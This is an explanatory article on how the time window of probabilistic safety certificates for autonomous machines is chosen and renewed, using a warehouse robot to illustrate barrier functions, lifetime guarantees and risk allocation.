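# Choosing and Renewing the Time Window of Safety Guarantees for Long-Running Autonomous Systems

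## What does a safety certificate with a time limit promise?

A safety certificate is a proof or statistical argument that a system will avoid a defined failure with at least a stated probability, under stated assumptions, over a stated period. Engineers build such arguments for car parts, aircraft electronics, software that protects nuclear plants and, more recently, robots and autonomous vehicles. Some of the terms reliability engineers use come from nineteenth-century maritime and life insurers, who needed a way to compute profitable rates, according to NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US standards agency.

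Many safety certificates cover a limited period, such as one mission or one year, and the machine often outlives it. A warehouse robot certified for one year may still be running on day 366, and its owner will want to know what last year's figure means now. Part of the answer is arithmetic, and the rest depends on exactly what the certificate covered.

### The parts of a certificate

Suppose a company buys a robot that carries pallets through a warehouse where people also work. The maker certifies that, with probability at least 99%, the robot will go one year without striking anyone. Written out in full, that certificate has six parts.

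| Part | In the robot's certificate |
|---|---|
| The system and its random disturbances | The robot with one particular version of its software, plus whatever varies by chance: wheel slip, sensor noise, people stepping into the aisle |
| The failure event | The robot strikes a person |
| The starting conditions | Brakes, battery and sensors within tolerance; the robot somewhere in the mapped aisles |
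| The assumptions | The floor plan stays as it is, and people move about as often and as fast as the maker's model supposes |
| The window | One year from 1 January |
| The probability bound | At least 99% |

The period a safety certificate covers is called its window, or "horizon" in technical writing. It can be measured in calendar time, operating hours, steps of a control program or number of tasks.

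*Stochastic Barrier Certificates in the Presence of Dynamic Obstacles* (Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2026) combines nearly all of this in one definition. It covers a system subject to random disturbances, with a safe set of states, a smaller set of permitted starting states, moving obstacles and a window of H steps. The aim is to bound the probability that the system stays in the safe set and clear of every obstacle at every step from 0 to H, starting from the worst permitted state. The 99% in the robot's certificate must therefore hold even if the robot begins the year in the worst condition the certificate allows.

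The probability in a one-year safety certificate has to hold for the year as a whole, which people easily misread. A robot with a 99% chance of getting through each day, given a clean record so far, has less than a 3% chance of a clean year. Wang and Gros (2021), in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, show how to convert a target for the whole mission into a target for each step. If an engineer controls the risk of each step separately and knows nothing about how the risks at different steps are related, each of N steps must be safe with probability at least 1 − (1 − S)/N to guarantee a probability S of safety for the whole mission. For the robot to have a 99% chance of a clean year, that means about 99.997% a day.

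A common way to prove such a guarantee is to give a score to every state the system can be in. *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) traces this method to Harold Kushner's work in the 1960s. The score is never negative, is at least 1 in any failed state, and is at most some small number α in any permitted starting state. It rises on average by no more than β per step, so after H steps the average score is at most α + βH. Because a failure requires a score of at least 1, the chance of a failure within the window is also at most α + βH. The certified probability of staying safe throughout the window is therefore at least 1 − (α + βH).

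If α is 0.001 for the robot and β adds up to 0.009 over a year, the bound is 99%. Over ten years, the same proof gives a bound of 90.9%, and at 111 years the bound is zero. A bound of zero means that the proof no longer guarantees anything, not that the robot is sure to hit someone.

### Failure probability and confidence

A collision can happen even when the certificate is correct. If 1,000 warehouses each run one robot with a true yearly failure probability of 1%, about ten of them will have a collision within a year. These collisions are due to chance, which the failure probability measures.

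Confidence concerns whether the 1% is right. Suppose the maker estimated wheel slip from tests in a dry spring. If those weeks were unrepresentative, the figure is wrong for all 1,000 robots and will be just as wrong next year, so running more robots does not reduce this uncertainty.

Wu and colleagues separate probability from confidence. They assume an engineer who knows how the system moves but has only a finite sample of the disturbances that act on it. They use ε to limit the chance that the system leaves its certified set of states in one step, and δ to limit the chance that the sample was misleading. In one of their examples, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.001, and the system stays safe for five steps with probability at least 0.9509, at 99.9% confidence. The probability is lower than for one step because 0.99 to the fifth power is about 0.951. The confidence is the same as for one step because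 all five steps rely on the same sample.

Reducing the failure probability ε and reducing the doubt δ also require different numbers of extra samples. This method needs at least (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + m) samples, where m is the number of adjustable coefficients in the score. With 15 coefficients, that comes to about 4,400. Cutting δ a thousandfold adds only about 1,400 more, while cutting ε tenfold multiplies the total by ten. But a smaller δ reduces only the doubt that comes from an unlucky draw of samples. The formula also assumes that the samples are drawn independently from the same distribution that the robot will meet at work, an assumption the dry spring violates.

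Doubt of this broader kind is harder to quantify. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) study safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. They compare the problem to weather forecasting. Suppose a forecaster predicts sun for tomorrow, and such forecasts have been wrong one time in twenty. The resulting 95% confidence describes the forecasting process and is separate from the forecast, even when the forecast is itself a probability. They also point out that a developer can be more confident in a weaker claim than in a stronger one.

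A complete statement therefore includes both numbers. In *What is Reliability?*, a NASA training presentation, Adams (2024) gives the example of a car's catalytic converter that works without failure for 80,000 miles or 8 years, under specified driving conditions and maintenance, with 0.9999 probability and 95% confidence. Adams calls quoting the probability alone "overly simplified".

Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that the robot's yearly failure probability is at most 1%, and knows nothing else about it. In the worst case, that probability is exactly 1% if the assessor is right and 100% if not, so the chance of a year without failure is 0.95 × 0.99, or about 94%. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) solves a much more general version of this problem for software, finding the lowest chance of failure-free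 future operation compatible with an assessor's partial beliefs and the record so far. The paper also notes that the beliefs that give this lowest chance differ from those that give the least confidence in an upper bound on the failure probability.

### Hazard, survival and thirty more years

Two quantities describe how risk builds up over time. The survival probability is the chance that no failure has happened by a given time. The hazard is the chance of failure in the next short interval, given no failure so far. NIST compares the hazard to a speedometer reading, which describes the current instant and may change in the next. In the NIST handbook, the term strictly applies only to first failures, which suits the robot because the certificate concerns its first collision.

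Now let the maker certify every year of the robot's life. Each certificate has the same form: given no collision before the year begins, the robot gets through that year with probability at least 99%. In other words, the yearly hazard never exceeds 1%. The chance of surviving several years is the product of these conditional chances:

survival over n years ≥ 0.99 × 0.99 × … × 0.99 = 0.99ⁿ

If a robot is guaranteed a 99% chance of hitting nobody in each year, the guarantee compounds to 90% over 10 years, 74% over 30 and 37% over 100. After 69 years it is below one half. The guarantee therefore allows about one robot in four to hit somebody within a thirty-year working life, even though the yearly figure sounds close to certainty.

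The multiplication requires each year's probability to be conditional on no collision before that year begins, but it does not require the years to be independent. Suppose the maker knows only that each calendar year, viewed from the day of delivery, carries at most a 1% chance of a collision. In the worst case, each year's collisions happen to different robots, so the chances add up instead of multiplying. The guaranteed chance of no collision is then 70% over 30 years and zero over 100.

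The multiplication above assumes a certificate for every year. If only the first year is certified, the owner cannot multiply by 99% again for the second year, because the first year's argument does not limit the hazard in that year.

For most products, NIST reports, a plot of the failure rate against age looks like a bathtub. The rate is high at first, while defective units fail over some weeks or months, then level for most of the working life, then rising as parts wear out. A first-year figure can therefore overstate the risk in the second year or greatly understate it in the tenth. One worked example in NIST's handbook concerns fuel pumps that run 800 hours a year and wear with use. About 30% fail within five years. The same formula gives about 3% for the first year, and compounding that 3% over five years would predict about 15%, half the correct figure. A pump that reaches its fifth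 year has nearly a 10% chance of failing during it.

Software does not wear out, but its risk of failure can still rise suddenly after a long period of running. The FAA (2015), the US aviation regulator, ordered operators of the Boeing 787 to shut down the aircraft's electrical power at regular intervals. It had found that a 787 powered continuously for 248 days could lose all its alternating current, because a software counter in the generator control units would overflow and send all the units into failsafe mode at the same moment. An operator who ran one of these aircraft for 200 days straight without a problem would have learned nothing about whether it was safe on day 249. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) later replaced the repeated shutdowns with a requirement to install new software.

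### Fixed, shrinking and receding windows

"One year" can also mean different things depending on where the year starts. A fixed window has a set start and a set end. A shrinking window is the time left until a fixed end date, and engineers recompute the probability for it as the mission proceeds. A receding window has a constant length and always starts now, so it moves forward with the system. For the robot, they look like this:

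```
month                  0       6       12      18
fixed, any day         [===============]
shrinking, month 0     [===============]
shrinking, month 6             [=======]
receding, month 0      [===============]
receding, month 6              [===============]
```

If the robot's hazard is constant, the shrinking figure climbs from 99% in January to about 99.5% in July and gets very close to 100% in late December. It rises only because less of the year remains in which the robot could hit someone, not because the robot has become safer. The receding figure stays at 99% every day because the end of its window keeps moving forward. This does not mean the robot has a 99% chance of staying safe over its whole lifetime, which has to be worked out separately.

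Readers of the technical literature should check its definitions. *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2024) calls the interval of constant length "fixed" and the remaining time "receding", but swaps the two labels in one equation.

A fixed window and a shrinking window that end on the same date can still give very different probabilities. Wang and Gros show that a controller that meets a 99% bound at the start of a mission guarantees nothing about the chance of finishing without failure from whatever state the system later reaches. By July, one robot may have worn brakes and a 95% chance of finishing the year without failure, while another has a 99.9% chance. Their result bounds only the average of these chances, which is at least the original 99% across all runs still free of failure.

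### Three ways a certificate stops applying

A robot whose certificate has lapsed may be as safe as it was the day before, but the certificate no longer gives its owner a reason to believe the stated level of safety.

In the simplest case, the period ends. On 1 January of the second year, the owner needs a renewal, which is a certificate covering the same system for a further window, even if the robot, its software and the warehouse have not changed.

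A certificate also does not apply if the system starts outside the certified conditions. If the brakes wear down in July, the original certificate still holds, because its 99% figure already allows for years that go badly. But the maker cannot start a new one-year window from that July state if the certificate requires good brakes at the start. The method of Mazouz and colleagues can lead to the same problem, because it bounds the chance that the system stays within the safe set, and the permitted starting states may be only a small part of that set. Wu and colleagues address this by certifying a set that the system also tends to stay in, so that each step usually ends where the next can begin. A robust invariant set is the strict version, which the system cannot leave under any disturbance in the assumed range. Wu and colleagues' guarantee applies only inside their certified set, which covers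 about 65% of the safe region in the example with ε at 0.01. A system in the other 35% may be fine but has no certificate.

Lastly, the system or its environment may change, as when the maker pushes a software update or the warehouse moves its shelving. The owner then needs recertification, a new certificate for what is now a different system. Such a change may have no set date, and the owner may not notice it. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a drone in a warehouse whose floor plan changes over time, and proposes a way to detect the problem from the drone's movements. If the certificate is valid, the drone's score should not rise on average. At each step, the monitor in effect bets that the score will rise, and its stake grows when the score rises and shrinks when it falls. The monitor raises an alarm if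 the stake reaches twenty times its starting value. With a valid certificate, the stake does not grow on average, so the chance of an alarm at any point during a run is at most 5%.

The alarm is evidence that the certificate no longer matches actual conditions. It does not by itself mean that the drone is about to crash. The 5% limit applies only to false alarms, so the absence of an alarm does not show that the certificate still holds, especially in parts of the warehouse where the drone has not yet flown.

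## When can a probabilistic guarantee hold forever?

A robot with exactly a 1% chance of striking someone each year has only about a 0.004% chance of reaching year 1,000 without striking anyone. A lifetime guarantee is a lower bound on the probability that the robot strikes no one over its whole operating life. If nobody plans to retire the robot, its maker cannot offer such a guarantee, because that probability will fall below any positive bound if the robot runs long enough.

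A smaller hazard only delays failure. If every step carries at least a probability h > 0 of failure, given no failure so far, the chance of surviving N steps is at most (1 − h)ᴺ, which falls towards zero as N grows. Cutting h a thousandfold makes this decline take about a thousand times as many steps. A guarantee can hold forever only if the hazard falls towards zero fast enough.

### Risks with a finite total

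Suppose the robot's risk of a collision, if it has had none before, is 1% in the first year, 0.5% in the second, 0.25% in the third, and keeps halving. These risks add up to 2%, so the robot has at least a 98% chance of never hitting anyone. Now suppose the risks are 1%, a half of 1%, a third of 1%, a quarter of 1% and so on. They also shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit, so the chance of having had no collision falls to zero. That chance takes nearly 10³⁰ years to drop below one half, so the time scale matters as much as the limit when an owner decides whether to worry.

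In general, a system has a positive chance of never failing exactly when the risks in its yearly windows have a finite sum and each is below 1. Call the risks h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on, each conditional on no earlier failure. The chance of surviving N windows is the product of the first N values of 1 − h. Since 1 − h is never more than e⁻ʰ, this product is at most e raised to minus the sum of the first N risks, so it goes to zero if the sum grows without limit. If the sum is finite, the risks after some window total less than one half, so a system that survives through that window has at least an even chance of never failing. Its chance of getting that far is also positive, because it is a product of finitely many numbers that are positive when each risk is below 1.

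Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026), in *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*, use a slightly different sum, which adds up the probability, as seen from the start, that the first failure happens at each step. A system can have only one first failure, so these probabilities add up exactly to the probability of ever failing. An engineer who accepts a lifetime failure probability ε must therefore keep the sum at or below ε. The sum can exceed ε even if the terms keep shrinking. With a constant 1% hazard per step, the terms are 1%, 0.99%, 0.98% and so on, and they add up to 100%.

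An owner can set a finite limit on total risk by giving each successive window a smaller share of a fixed risk budget, but the machine still has to stay within those shares. Software can do this if it contains no faults, because it then has no risk to add up. A physical system subject to random disturbances needs a different method, which the following example illustrates.

### One rule, two kinds of disturbance

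Let x be a robot's sideways distance from the centre line of an aisle, in any convenient unit, and let the safe range run from −2 to 2. At each step the controller halves the distance, and then a random push w moves the robot:

x′ = 0.5x + w

Suppose first that the push never exceeds 1 in either direction. At the edge of the safe range, x is 2. The controller halves it to 1, and the worst push brings it back to 2. The robot can reach the edge but never cross it, so the safe range is a robust invariant set and survival is certain over any period. This argument uses no probabilities, so it holds no matter how often large pushes come or whether they come in runs.

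Now suppose that w is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation 0.4. The robot is safest at the centre, where only a push larger than 2, or five standard deviations, takes it out of range. Such a push has a probability of about 5.7 in 10 million. The risk is higher everywhere else, and at the edge it is about 0.6%. Since every step carries at least the risk at the centre, the probability of surviving 10 million steps is at most about 0.3%. At ten steps a second, 10 million steps take less than twelve days.

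The true figure is much worse, because the robot does not start each step from the centre. Once the motion has settled, x has a standard deviation of about 0.46, and about 15 steps in a million end outside the range. The first failure comes after a little under two hours on average.

A better controller would not make the guarantee hold forever. In an example from *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (Cosner, Culbertson and Ames, 2024), the controller can put the system anywhere at each step, but Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 then moves it. The safe range is −1 to 1. Even with the best choice, which is always the centre, the system has at least a 30% chance of leaving the safe range at each step. According to *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2023), if the safe set contains a region that the system never leaves once inside, the probability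 of staying safe forever is the probability of reaching that region safely. Otherwise, it is zero. The paper puts systems with added Gaussian noise in the second case.

### Barrier functions

Engineers usually cannot work out the hazard of a complicated system from every state. Instead, they use a score called a barrier function, which is at least 1 in any failed state. The same method gave the warehouse robot its 1 − (α + βH) bound. If the score starts no higher than B0 and rises by at most c on average in one step from any safe state, the probability of failure within N steps is at most B0 + cN.

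1. For a window of N steps, set aside an allowance of cN for future rises, and take c out of it at every step. The score plus the remaining allowance starts at no more than B0 + cN. It never rises on average, since the allowance loses at least as much as the score can be expected to gain.
2. Stop at the first failure, or after N steps if there is none. The average of the combined total is still at most B0 + cN. Every run that ended in failure contributes at least 1 to that average and no run contributes less than 0, so the probability of failure is at most B0 + cN.

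With B0 = 0.01 and c = 0.0001, the bound is 2% after 100 steps, 5% after 400, and 100% after 9,900, at which point it guarantees nothing.

If c is zero, the bound no longer depends on N, and the failure probability is at most B0 however long the system runs. With B0 = 0.01, the system stays safe for its whole lifetime with probability at least 99%. This follows from Ville's inequality. If a quantity is never negative and never rises on average, the chance that it ever exceeds a given level is at most its starting value divided by that level. The drone monitor's 5% limit on false alarms comes from the same inequality.

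In the 1960s, Kushner's *Stochastic Stability and the Design of Feedback Controls* showed that the chance of a score ever reaching a level λ is at most its starting value divided by λ, as long as the score does not rise on average. In *Finite time stochastic stability and the analysis of tracking systems*, Kushner (1966) studied the chance of crossing a level before a stated time T. *Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (2004) presented a way to find such scores by computer for systems whose rules are polynomials. Prajna (2005) developed the method further in *Optimization-Based Methods for Nonlinear and Hybrid Systems Verification*, again using scores that do not rise on average.

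Many systems have no useful score of that kind. *Temporal Logic Verification of Stochastic Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (Jagtap, Soudjani and Zamani, 2018) therefore lets the score rise by up to c per step, which gives a bound on the probability of failure that grows with the length of the window. *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control* (Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan, 2019) lets the permitted rise depend on the state. Cosner and colleagues replaced Ville's inequality with Freedman's, which often gives a tighter bound when the score cannot jump far in one step, although this bound also weakens as the window gets longer.

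The bound on the probability of failure can grow even when the system is not getting more dangerous. Chen, Li and Yin (2025), in *On the Construction of Barrier Certificate*, stress that barrier certificates give only a lower bound on the probability of safety, and the gap can be wide. In one of Laurenti and Lahijanian's examples, a point starts within 0.25 of zero and takes ten random steps with standard deviation 0.1, in a safe range from −1 to 1. A computer search for a good score certified a survival probability of 82.75%, while elementary probability puts the true figure above 98%. Much of the gap comes from c, which has to cover the worst state in the safe range, here one near the edge that the point will probably never visit. Laurenti and Lahijanian also tried the crudest score, 0 inside the range and 1 outside. At the edge a single step fails about half the time, so c is about 0.5,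 and the certified probability over ten steps is zero.

In the aisle example with Gaussian pushes, no score with c = 0 and B0 below 1 exists, because its existence would imply a positive chance of surviving forever, and that chance is zero. If the pushes are limited to 1, even the crudest score works, because it stays at 0 forever. A designer who keeps failing to find a score with c = 0 would like to know whether to keep looking.

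### Wu, Ong and Xue's theorem

A theorem in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) covers a large class of systems. These systems move in steps by a known, continuous rule, with independent disturbances drawn from one distribution, which may be unknown. The disturbances lie in a known bounded range, and every neighbourhood of every point in that range has a positive probability. The safe set is compact, which for ordinary spaces means that it is bounded and includes its edges. Under these conditions, some state has a positive chance of staying safe forever if and only if the safe set contains a robust invariant set.

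One direction is immediate, because a system that starts in a robust invariant set stays there. For the other direction, let V(x) be the probability of staying safe forever from state x, and suppose V is positive somewhere. Because the safe set is compact, V reaches its highest value, m, in at least one state. From such a state, the average of V over the possible next states must also be m. No next state can have a value above m, so almost every next state must have the value m. With probability 1, the system therefore keeps moving between states with value m and never leaves the safe set. So m is 1, which means the system is certain to stay safe forever from at least one state.

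The last step replaces "with probability 1" by "under every disturbance in the range". Suppose some disturbance could push the system out of the set of best states. Since the rule is continuous, all disturbances close to that one would push it out too. Together they have a positive probability, which contradicts the previous step.

In the aisle example, survival was certain when the pushes were limited to exactly 1 in either direction. If they instead fill the range from −1.01 to 1.01, the probability of survival goes to zero over time. When the robot is at the centre or to the right of it, seven pushes in a row between 1.008 and 1.01 are enough to take it past 2, and seven equally strong pushes the other way take it past −2 from the left. Such a run may be extremely rare, but it has the same positive probability in every block of seven steps. The theorem gives no time scale, and the robot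 might still run for millennia before it fails.

Whether the safe set is bounded also matters. Suppose a gambler with favourable odds bets a fixed stake forever, and every solvent state counts as safe. A long enough losing streak can ruin the gambler from any fortune, so there is no robust invariant set. The gambler still has a positive chance of never going broke, because the fortune tends to grow, and the risk of ruin shrinks with it fast enough that the total risk over all bets is finite. A warehouse aisle is bounded, so a robot there cannot keep reducing its risk by moving ever farther from danger.

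Part of the theorem already appears in a 2021 survey, *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems*. It reports that lifetime survival is zero everywhere in a compact safe set exactly when the set contains no absorbing set, a region that the system stays in with probability 1. The survey lists computing such regions as an open problem. Wu, Ong and Xue add that the region is also robustly invariant when the disturbances can fall anywhere in their range. An engineer can therefore look for it using only the rule and the range, without knowing how likely each disturbance is.

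The method has two stages. The first computes a robust invariant set S inside the safe set. The second uses a finite sample of disturbances to certify starting states outside S. It searches for a second score that is positive in the region to be certified and, with probability at least 1 − ε at each step, grows by a factor of at least γ > 1 until the system enters S. Because the score is bounded above outside S, it can grow only a limited number of times, K, before the system enters S. The system therefore reaches S within K steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ᴷ. In terms of the finite-sum condition, the risk is at most ε at each of at most K steps and zero once the system is in S.

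One example is a point moving in a disc of radius 1. At each step, its distance r from the centre is multiplied by 0.5 + (0.4 + r²)d, where the disturbance d lies between −1 and 1. With d = 1 the factor is 0.9 + r², which is below 1 only if r² is less than 0.1. The largest robust invariant set is therefore an inner disc with 10% of the area, and worst-case analysis cannot certify any state outside it. But in the simulation, d follows a narrow bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of about 0.07. With ε at 0.03 and 99.9% confidence, the two-stage method certified 86.9% of the disc. The guarantee weakens with distance from S, from 97% for states within one step of it to 86% within five and 63% within fifteen.

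For the point at distance 0.45, the lifetime bound is 0.97 squared, or 94.09%. The earlier method of Wu, Wagner and colleagues multiplies by 0.97 for every step of the window, so its bound for the same point is close to zero beyond 100 steps. The true probability is above 99.999%, because only a disturbance of nearly five standard deviations would keep the point out of the inner disc at the next step. The method cannot reach that figure because it uses only samples from the distribution, not the distribution itself.

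The first stage does not have to find the largest invariant set. In a second example, a model of two interacting species, Wu, Ong and Xue replaced an invariant set covering 65.6% of the safe region with one covering 11.6%, and the share they could certify fell only from 93.7% to 89.1%.

### When disturbances have no sure limit

Wu, Ong and Xue assume that the range of pushes is known, but nobody knows the largest push a robot will ever receive. The 99.9% confidence in their example accounts for the chance of an unrepresentative sample, not for error in the assumed range. More sampling cannot establish the range, because after a million pushes below 1, the next million could still include one above 1.

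Some disturbances have a real limit. A motor has a maximum torque, and software can cap a command before it reaches the wheels. No such cap applies to the force of a forklift backing into the robot. An engineer can choose a generous range to be safe, and the guarantee still holds if the true range is narrower. But a generous range may leave no invariant set, as happened in the aisle when the range grew from 1 to 1.01. If the chosen range is too narrow, the guarantee fails.

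The Gaussian model has the same weakness, because it also rests on a claim about pushes that nobody has observed. Over 100 steps, the two models of the aisle nearly agree, with survival certain under limited pushes and above 99.8% under Gaussian ones. Over an endless life, the probability of survival is 100% under limited pushes but zero under Gaussian ones. Data from a short window can hardly distinguish the models, so it cannot support either lifetime figure. *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds* (2025) describes using the probability of leaving the safe set within a finite time as a promising approach when noise is Gaussian, because staying inside forever is so hard to guarantee.

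A middle course is to bound how often a disturbance might exceed the assumed range. Suppose the system is safe whenever disturbances stay within the range, and the chance of exceeding it is at most one in a trillion per step. At ten steps a second, thirty years contain about 9.5 billion steps, so the system stays safe for the whole period with probability at least 99%. This guarantee is useful over a long window, but it does not hold forever. The one-in-a-trillion bound also has to come from physics or design, since no practical test would contain enough steps to show it.

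A lifetime guarantee can sometimes hold even when disturbances are unbounded. Cordiano and colleagues show that the probabilities of first failing at each step can add up to a small enough total if the noise fades over time or shrinks with the state. If the aisle rule becomes x′ = 0.5x + xw, with the same Gaussian w, each push is proportional to the robot's distance from the centre, and the average of x² falls by 59% at every step. For a robot that starts at 0.5, the chances of being outside the range at each later step add up to at most 4.4%, so it has a better than 95% chance of staying safe forever. This fits the theorem's pattern because a robot exactly at the centre gets no push and never leaves. In one of Kushner's two worked examples, the noise is proportional to one of the system's variables, and the system comes to rest with probability 1 if the noise is not too strong. In the other,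 the noise is constant, so the average score falls only outside a region around the resting point, and the bound applies only until the system reaches that region.

Few machines work under noise that vanishes when they are in the right place, since a robot on the centre line still has imperfect sensors and people around it. These results also all assume that the rule stays the same. If the aisle robot's steering wears until it removes only 40% of the distance at each step instead of half, the worst case at the edge becomes 0.6 × 2 + 1 = 2.2, so the robot can leave the safe range even though no push exceeds 1. If the pushes can take any value from −1 to 1, the safe range no longer contains any robust invariant set, and the probability of lifetime survival drops from 1 to 0.

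## How long should the certified window be?

Few machines meet the conditions for a lifetime guarantee, so the guarantee usually needs an end date. If the window is too short, a machine can satisfy its certificate even though a later failure is already unavoidable. If it is too long, the assumptions go out of date, and the proof becomes too weak to be useful or takes too much computation.

### The shortest useful window

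A car travelling at 30 m/s towards a wall, with brakes that slow it by 6 m/s every second, needs 5 seconds and 75 m to stop. Suppose the car is 70 m from the wall, and a safety check looks only at the next 2 seconds. The check finds no collision, because the car covers at most 60 m in that time. But even with full braking from this moment, the car hits the wall after about 3.7 seconds, at nearly 8 m/s.

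A 5-second window would reveal the problem because it covers the time the car needs to brake to a stop. If the car stops without hitting anything and nothing can run into it, it is in a robust invariant set, so it stays safe after the window ends. The window therefore has to be at least as long as the machine needs to reach a state where it can stay safe, starting from the worst state it is allowed to be in. For the same car at 40 m/s, that is 6.7 seconds.

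The danger grows if a controller acts only when the check fails. A shield is a filter that blocks an agent's riskier actions. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) describes one that allows an action if the agent could still stay safe for the next h steps with a required probability. If bad luck leaves the agent with no such action, the shield allows only actions about as safe as the safest one left. With a 2-second look-ahead, such a shield would not make the car brake until it was 48 m from the wall, and the car would hit the wall at 18 m/s.

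A short check can work if it includes a condition on where the machine ends up. The 2-second check could require that the car still have room to stop at the end. Wang and colleagues use a similar idea with probabilities. They compute in advance the chance of staying safe over the next 100 steps from each state, so the controller only has to keep that chance from falling too low at each moment. In one test, the system fails if its state drops below 1, but its controls already stop working at 1.5. Three controllers based only on the immediate future let the state reach 1.5, and the expected probability of safety went to zero. The controller that used the long-term probability kept it near 0.8.

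The window must also last until the next review and the decision that follows it. Suppose the owner of a warehouse robot inspects its brakes every 30 days, needs 10 days to analyse the results and waits 20 days for new parts. A 30-day certificate would expire before the analysis was finished, so the window has to be at least 60 days to cover all three periods. The owner could use a shorter window and park the robot whenever its certificate lapses, but the operator of an aircraft in flight cannot do this.

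On a fast robot, software does the reviewing. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) trained a fall predictor for a simulated four-legged robot and compared it with one designed to look less far ahead. When random pushes hit the robot on flat ground, their predictor warned about 30 steps (0.6 seconds) before a fall, compared with 12 steps for the other. In the last five steps of each run, it classed 8% of failed runs as safe, against 17% for the other predictor. But it also raised false alarms in 7% of safe runs, against 2%.

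### Why not certify for longer?

Some assumptions behind a certificate stay true longer than others. If there is a 5% chance each month that warehouse staff will move the shelving, the floor plan has a 90% chance of staying accurate for two months but only a 54% chance of staying accurate for a year. A one-year guarantee of 99% that depends on the floor plan would be unreliable from the start, unless someone watches for changes and withdraws the certificate when one happens.

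Shorter windows also have mathematical advantages. The barrier bound on the probability of failure grows with every extra step, and the amount of computation can grow much faster. If three things can happen at each step, 10 steps allow 59,049 sequences, and 20 steps allow about 3.5 billion. Engineers can avoid listing them by computing the chance of surviving one step from every state, using those figures to get the chance for two steps, and so on. The work then grows only in proportion to the number of steps, but it requires a figure for every state, and a complicated machine has too many states for this. Engineers can instead estimate the probability by sampling. Wang and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs for each estimate, which is a million steps if each run lasts 100 steps. If one run in 100,000 fails, there is still about a 90% chance that none of the 10,000 will.

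### Calendar time, hours, tasks and fleets

A year is a natural unit for a contract, but risk may build up with hours of use rather than calendar time. Suppose the maker based the robot's 1% yearly collision figure on a single shift, about 2,000 hours a year, and the owner then moves to three shifts. If every hour of driving carries the same risk, the chance of a collision in a year rises to about 3%, though the certificate still covers the full year. At three shifts, a certificate for 2,000 operating hours would run out after four months.

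Operating hours can mislead too. Seals and batteries age while a machine is parked. Counting hours when a robot is switched on but standing still makes the risk per hour look lower than the risk per hour of driving. The Boeing 787 generator fault depended on how long the aircraft had been powered continuously, so counting flight hours would not have tracked it. When more than one process causes failures, a certificate can set more than one limit and expire at whichever comes first.

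Measuring risk per task can make a large risk look tiny. If a robot has a 99.999% chance of moving each pallet without a collision and moves 300 pallets a day, 300 days a year, it has only about a 41% chance of a year without a collision.

The size of the fleet matters as well. A maker with 200 robots, each with a 99% chance of a year without a collision, should expect two collisions a year. If the robots fail independently, the chance of no collisions across the fleet is about 13%. If all 200 share a software fault that has a 1% chance of showing up each year, the fleet has a 99% chance of no collisions and a 1% chance of 200. The expected number is two in both cases, so the maker also needs to know whether the robots are likely to fail together.

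### Dividing a risk budget

An engineer who has chosen a window often needs to divide its total permitted risk among smaller pieces. The usual tool is the union bound, also called Boole's inequality. Let p₁ be the probability that the robot is outside its safe range at step 1, p₂ the probability at step 2, and so on up to step N. Now count the steps in each run at which the robot is out of range. The average count is p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N. Every run with at least one violation adds at least 1 to the count, so

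P(at least one violation) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N

This holds whether or not the steps are independent. To guarantee 99% safety over 1,000 steps, the engineer can divide the allowed 1% chance of failure equally among them. Each step may then fail with probability at most 0.001%, so it must be safe with probability at least 99.999%.

If violations at different steps are independent, the bound is nearly exact, and the true risk over 1,000 steps is 0.995%. But a robot that is out of range at one step will often still be out of range at the next. Suppose every excursion lasts 50 steps. Each bad run then contains 50 violations, so an average of 0.01 violations per run means that only 0.02% of runs contain any. The engineer has made the robot fifty times safer than the target requires, and probably slower.

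*Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via Sample Average Approximation* (2023) notes that this excess caution grows with the number of time steps. It can grow even when the mission and the robot's motion stay the same. A 100-second mission has 1,000 steps at 10 steps a second but 10,000 at 100 steps a second, which raises the requirement to 99.9999% per step.

One remedy, used in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023), is to penalize a controller once for each unsafe run, however long the run stays unsafe. In a numerical example, this did better than a method based on the union bound. Wang and Gros mention another remedy, the Bonferroni inequalities, which correct for some of the correlation between successive steps.

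The shares can differ between constraints, as long as they add up to no more than the total (*Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection*, 2026). Suppose 20 of the robot's 1,000 steps take it through a narrow doorway. Equal shares leave just 0.02% for the doorway, which may force the robot to move very slowly there. The engineer could instead assign 0.9% to the doorway and spread the remaining 0.1% over the 980 easy steps. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) credits Ono and Williams with this idea, called risk allocation, and compares it to dividing up a limited resource. Wang and Gros object that finding the best division takes a lot of computation and that the result is still too cautious.

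A lifetime risk budget is harder to divide if the robot has no retirement date. Suppose the owner accepts a 1% chance of a collision over the robot's whole life. Equal shares over 30 years allow a risk of 1 in 3,000 each year, but leave nothing after year 30. To cover an unlimited number of years, the shares must shrink so that their sum never exceeds 1%. The owner could start at 0.5% and halve the share every year. The shares shrink more slowly if year k gets 1% divided by k(k + 1), and they still add up to 1%.

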